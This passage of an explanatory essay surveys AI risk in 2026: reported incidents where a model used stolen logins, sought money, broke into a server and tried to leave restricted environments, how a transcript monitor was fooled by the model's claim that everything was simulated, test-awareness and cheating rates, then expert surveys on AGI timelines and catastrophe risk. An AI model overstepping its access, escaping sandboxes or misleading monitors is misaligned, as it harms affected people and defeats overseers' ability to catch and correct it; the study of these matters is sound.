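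Some of this resembles the power-seeking that Omohundro predicted. Mythos 5 looked for money and used other people's login details because both would help it finish an exercise, much as his chess robot would to win games. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, however, it found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide what had happened. Breaking into a server is weak evidence that a machine is trying to take over the world, because a machine that would do anything to complete an exercise might break in too. But a machine like that can still do great damage if someone gives it a large enough task.

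### Machines that work on their successors

In 2009, Shulman and colleagues listed four conditions that research on moral machines had taken for granted. The first was that people design the machine and it cannot alter its own architecture.

Outside experiments, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people are using it, so the condition mostly holds in that narrow sense. But models now do much of the work on their successors. According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. These percentages measure lines of code, and people may still write the most important lines.

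Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure that covers research as well as code. The figures here come from a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each type of work, from no AI at all to no human at all. In August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant roughly that Claude did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. A separate copy of Claude judged the level of automation, so the figures could contain a bias that Anthropic's staff would not notice.

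If AI made 26% of research work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Anthropic's estimate in August was consistent with this kind of bottleneck. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

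The first condition no longer describes who does the work, but it still describes who decides, because people choose what to build and approve the results. Shulman and colleagues worried about a machine that would want to rewrite its own goals. A model that helps to build the next one could pass on a fault without any such desire. For instance, a model that tends to conclude that tests won't check something may do the same when it writes the tests for its successor.

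### Who is stronger

The second condition was that people are more powerful than the machines, and so can give them reasons to cooperate. This still holds in the most basic sense, because developers can switch off or withdraw any current model. But developers have to notice a problem first, and AI agents now do far more than people can monitor.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automated monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Other monitors review finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which around 50 reach a person. People's control over the agents therefore depends heavily on other AI systems.

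Those systems can be fooled. When Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on a claim in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without access to that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. This weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point about readable plans. A plan in plain English is easier to check than a mass of numbers, but it can also mislead the checker, which in this case was another AI reviewing transcripts in bulk.

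Other safeguards did better. A classifier in one of Anthropic's coding products, which checks each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run so closely resembled a normal exercise. In a few trials, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, but only in simple ways. Anthropic's newest monitors reliably catch all the main incidents, though the company already knew what such incidents looked like when it tested the monitors.

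None of this explains why current models behave well when they do. The reason matters little as long as people can enforce the limits on what models do, but it would matter a great deal if people ever lost that ability.

### Tests and real use

Shulman and colleagues' third condition was that people can test a machine in circumstances much like those in which it will be used. A test is less informative if the machine can tell that it is being tested, and models now often consider whether they are. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's testing of models before release. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

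A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. cheema reports that Mythos 5.2 met this measure in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how the choices changed, or by how much, which someone would need to know to adjust the audit results.

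Two outside results suggest that the answer varies. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat on a task. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

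Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose raised its score, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. Models that often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between test and real use. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so developers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from its score.

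The incidents revealed a problem that was not on the 2009 list. Shulman and colleagues feared a machine that would be harmless in a test and dangerous in the world, whereas Mythos 5 maintained that it was being tested when its situation was real. A model that takes more risks when it classifies its situation as a test will be dangerous whenever it is wrong, which is a good practical reason for the constitution's request that Claude behave the same whether or not it is being tested.

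Good results have limits for similar reasons. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and called this its most encouraging finding. It added that the models might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a test, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Even a realistic test could miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 150 runs without misbehaving, yet it would misbehave in about 20,000 of a million such tasks. A clean record also doesn't show what a much more capable system would do with options that no current model has.

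### Small steps, with late supervision

The last condition was that development proceeds in small steps, with people correcting each version before the next. Much of 2026 fits this. Developers released new versions every few months, and Anthropic used the incidents to check whether its newer models were any better. It built a simulated security exercise that could not be solved within the rules, and other tasks that gave the model an incentive to leave its restricted environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

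| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Tried to leave its restricted environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The models also correctly identified the situation as fake, and the newest ones did severe harm only in runs where their output described it as fake.

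The jump to 82% shows a risk of relying on small steps, since a new version can be a modest advance in most respects and still behave much worse than the last. Anthropic says it saw no sign of misalignment this severe when it audited Mythos 5 before release. The audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The lower rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may not show that supervision worked as intended, because Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning when it trained them. Anthropic found the same improvement in a separate test, which put each model through 12 scenarios five times and graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the fault in Mythos 5. Its best guess is that changes made for other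 reasons, including extra alignment training, helped the other two models.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations that studied the UK incident disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were in a test. The failure of the third condition thus weakens the fourth, since people can correct a machine step by step only if their tests show whether the last correction worked.

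Anthropic was also slow to detect the earliest of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. Staff came across it in August while gathering material for METR's investigation, after the company had already disclosed the other three. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The damage was small enough that the seven-month delay did not matter much, but over roughly the same period the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter.

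## What experts expect now, and why they differ

Experts still disagree widely about the future of AI, although they have had real incidents and measured speed-ups to consider since the 2023 surveys. The median expert on one panel expects AGI in 2050, while the median respondent to a survey of AI safety leaders expects it in 2033. Estimates of the risk differ even more, partly because each survey team asks different people about a different kind of disaster.

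### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. It plans to question the same people regularly for three years to see when they change their minds. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, while 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, so "expert" has a broader meaning here than in the AI Impacts surveys, which covered people who publish AI research.

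The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

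Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's forecast.

The panel's expectations had risen a little since the summer of 2025. The institute rates how much a technology changes society on a ten-point scale, where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

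Individual experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. Suppose half the experts centre their forecasts on 2040 and half on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Disagreement and individual uncertainty would then contribute equally to the variation, so half of it would remain even if the experts all agreed.

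### The risk if progress is fast or slow

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. The panel considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers.

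| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before then. Carlsmith's low probability for his fifth premise relies on the same hope.

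The 10% is easy to misquote, because it applies only if progress is rapid. The experts' overall estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). From these figures one can work out roughly how likely the panel must think rapid progress is. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities and rapid progress had probability q, the overall risk by 2050 would be

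5% × q + 1% × (1 − q) = 2%

which gives q = 25%. The figures for 2030 give nearly the same answer, 24%. Using 25% for the last column gives 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4% by 2100. This leaves out the panel's moderate scenario and again combines medians, so it is a rough estimate. But it suggests that anyone who quotes the 10% without its condition more than doubles what the panel believes.

The panel also expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. In June and July 2026, the median expert forecast that American life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the experts expected life satisfaction to stay about the same in either case.

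### A corrected error

The institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute's 2025 report wrongly described as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The share of a panel that will call progress rapid is different from the probability that progress will be rapid, just as a candidate's share of the vote is different from their chance of winning. Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but only the second thinks rapid progress is possible.

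Readers pointed out the mistake, and a blogger called titotal helped persuade the Forecasting Research Institute that they were right. The institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, and titotal then published a full explanation of the error. According to the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The 25% calculated above is close, but it comes from different questions, so the error doesn't affect it.

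### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London thought that asking researchers for probabilities of disaster hid how varied their opinions were. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered this question. They sorted the answers by hand into about fifty categories, sometimes putting one answer in two or three.

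| Worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% figure as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on "long-term, speculative risks". They conclude that most researchers regard AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. About 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

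The result conflicts less with the AI Impacts surveys than it seems to, because a person's greatest worry may not be the worst outcome they think possible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but is certain that AI will spread misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as their greatest worry.

The team also counted worries about controlling AI separately from worries about extinction. Partly for this reason, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story". Even with alignment, control and disempowerment added, the total is at most 8.4%.

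The team published the paper in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024, before AI agents were doing much of the work at leading laboratories.

### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting, estimated the probability that humans would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

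The safety leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, seventeen years before the LEAP experts' date. Different definitions are unlikely to explain the gap. The safety leaders' definition requires AI to be able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. This includes manual jobs, which LEAP leaves out, and several respondents said that including them made their dates later. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, because it covers every non-physical occupation and requires a system to outperform very good professionals.

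Selection is a better explanation. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it dangerous has more reason to work in AI safety and to attend a meeting about existential security. One reader commented that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The survey's organiser accepted that the group was selected, but said the answers still showed a wide range of views.

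Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected timing account for only about 6% of the variation in the group's risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would make every other risk arrive sooner. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though many had technical doubts about explosive growth.

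The sample can't show how common these views are, because the team invited 182 people and found many of the 25 it interviewed through papers on self-improvement, personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. The interviews are more useful for understanding the reasons people gave.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Each side also had a reason to distrust the other. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Companies benefit when investors believe bold predictions, and researchers who already believe those predictions are more likely to join the companies.

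Many of the company researchers' colleagues have since made similar worries public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. By August there were 1,224 of them, according to Field's newsletter, The Attack Surface. The petition shows that many insiders are worried, but not what share of them, because there is no count of those who read it and didn't sign.

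### Individual estimates

Well-known people's estimates of the risk get more attention than most surveys, but each is one person's opinion. People often call such an estimate a "p(doom)", usually without defining "doom". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and that Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a figure of 25%, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

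Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside an AI laboratory can use a 10% estimate of extinction risk as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outside the laboratory, almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. These views can both be right, since a person can be very unsure of the number and still think the risk is far too high.

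The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly opinions can change. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and 90% by 2195, according to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, gave a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

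The LEAP experts' answers from the spring imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference between their view and the AI Futures Project's may come from timing, because the LEAP panel answered before most of the year's news. But the AI Futures Project is a small group whose members have long taken fast progress seriously, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right.

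### What counts as a catastrophe

Much of the apparent disagreement about risk disappears when one looks at what each group was estimating.

| Outcome | Deadline | Who answered | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | LEAP experts | 62% |
| AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale | Within five years | 272 international experts | Over 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |
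| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2050 | LEAP experts | 2% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 AI safety leaders | 25% |

The second row comes from *Prioritizing risks from AI*, whose experts considered 24 kinds of risk. A loss of just over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which by Carlsmith's comparison is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. This low threshold helps explain why they sound much more alarmed than the LEAP experts, who gave a 62% chance to an event of roughly that cost and a 2% chance to one that would kill more than 800 million people.

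Even one person's beliefs can produce very different headline figures. In the comments on the safety leaders' survey, one reader put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. The same reader mostly agreed with estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that a takeover would kill about half of living people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. Combining these figures gives:

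- a 35% chance of a takeover
- an average of 17.5% of people killed (0.35 × 0.5)
- a chance of extinction of about 9% (0.35 × 0.25)

A journalist could call any of these numbers the reader's p(doom). Reporting the 25% without the words "if AI takes over" would make extinction look almost three times as likely as these beliefs imply.

Disempowerment is harder to define than death. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. So two people who expect the same future could give different answers about disempowerment.

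### Whether knowing the arguments changes minds

Field tested another explanation, that sceptical experts don't know the arguments. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's figures.) Only 8% said they knew coherent extrapolated volition well or fairly well.

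Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that AI could always be turned off (correlation −0.30).

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and causation could run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms from their work.

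In a better test within the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions barely changed, and the differences between the readings were too small to draw conclusions from. A few minutes' reading doesn't give someone a thorough knowledge of a subject, and only 87 people reached the final part. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments.

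Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" may matter less than it seems. Most respondents were unfamiliar with it, but about half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers who worry about AI also belong to two communities that often distrust each other. AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms, such as biased decisions and the misuse of personal data, while AI safety researchers have given more attention to what much more capable systems might do. One reader of the safety leaders' survey observed that people who worry about present harms and don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

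The choice of whom to survey can therefore favour one community. Margaret Mitchell complained that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences, and the summit drew almost entirely on people concerned with existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL surveyed a much broader group, but they also had a view of their own, arguing that AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones that fall unequally on people.

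Part of this dispute is about values, so better forecasts won't settle it. Two people can agree that AI has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 and still disagree about whether to work on that risk or on discrimination today. Experience also affects what people notice. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of men.

Both communities worry about the concentration of power. UCL's respondents named this slightly more often than existential risk. Among the safety leaders, 73% wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average the group leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

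### Forecasts against events

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about fourteen months after the panel answered.

The experts weren't wrong to think it more likely than not, but they probably expected it much later. A 60% chance spread over fifteen years at a steady rate is about 6% a year, which gives only about a 7% chance of success within fourteen months. One early success could be luck, but other forecasts were also too slow. In spring 2026 a survey asked the experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median answer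 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders have a financial reason to predict fast progress, but their forecasts for this period were mostly only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

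Some forecasts are hard to score even after the event. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the suspension because the models were already public.

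The panel's underestimates are a reason to take its rapid scenario more seriously. In the rough calculation above, raising the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% doubles the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, from 4% to 8%. Even if rapid progress were certain, the risk would be 10%, still below the safety leaders' 25%. The rest of the gap depends on what people think very capable AI would do, and on whether they count it as a catastrophe if humanity survives but permanently loses power.
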